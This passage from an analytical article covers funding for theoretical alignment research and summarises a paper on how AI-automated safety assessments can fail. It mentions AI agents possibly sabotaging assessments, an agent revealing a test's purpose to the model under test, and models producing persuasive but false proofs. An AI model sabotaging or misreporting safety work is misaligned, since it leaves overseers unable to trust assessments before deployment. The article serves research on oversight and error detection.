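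OpenAI paid a modest amount for insurance against its own approach failing, whereas Coefficient Giving made a large bet on getting results soon. The insurance argument is easier to accept, since it requires only that some theory might turn out to matter, but it gives a funder little reason to spend $160 million in one place.

UK AISI had promised to open another round in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now states, without giving a reason, that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The departure of Irving and others for Resolution may have contributed. Theorists outside Resolution have lost a source of funding that was open to work on almost every theory in the field.

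### Whether AI models can do the research

Resolution's plan depends on automation, and two of its founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, had just explained how automated alignment research could go wrong. In May 2026, they and two colleagues at UK AISI published *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents help assess whether the next generation of agents is safe, and people gradually hand over more of the work. They argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

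Some parts of a safety assessment have no clear standard of success, and people judge them badly. Researchers can't safely test whether a very powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. They also have to combine many results that may depend on the same assumption.

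Human researchers also make mistakes in both tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Many agents share the same parameters and training data, so they may all make the same mistake. Some of their arguments may also be too difficult for people to follow.

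In most sciences, later experiments expose errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an aether, until experiments and relativity eventually changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct their errors in time, because people could deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices that its safety assessment was wrong.

Resolution's check by proof partly addresses this. Bowkis and colleagues give proving a mathematical result as an example of a task with clear standards, so a research program with more proofs in it should be easier to supervise. But researchers still have to judge the definitions and assumptions, and Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. The founders also plan to have models do informal mathematics, which a computer can't check the way it can check a fully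 formal proof, and Bowkis and colleagues cite persuasive but false proofs as an error that models already make.

In the example with 1,000 ideas, the experiment and the proof might both rely on the same mistaken definition. If half the wrong ideas that pass the experiment then also pass the proof, about 8 of the 58 remaining ideas would be right, or 14% instead of 45%. Having a model from another company check the work, as Resolution intends, should remove some shared mistakes, but it won't help much with those that both models learned from the same human papers.

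The founders accept much of this. They are not confident that automation will work in time, and they cite the warning in their announcement. They reply that researchers in one area may notice an obstacle that others have missed, which is another argument for putting many projects in one organisation.

Later evidence has not settled the question. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) studied ten failures that researchers could measure with public benchmarks or automated audits, and included a comparison with 28 people who had experience in AI safety and had published on the relevant failure. The result is encouraging for problems that are already defined and measurable. But the paper acknowledges, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that it may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Much theoretical alignment research is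 of that kind.

Resolution could test its approach by planting errors in proofs, definitions and experiments and recording how many its staff and models catch. If they catch errors in proofs but miss bad definitions, more automation would mostly produce correct theorems about the wrong things. The test would be imperfect because people can only plant errors they have thought of, but it would give Coefficient Giving a measure of research quality to consider alongside hiring and compute when it decides on the remaining $52 million.
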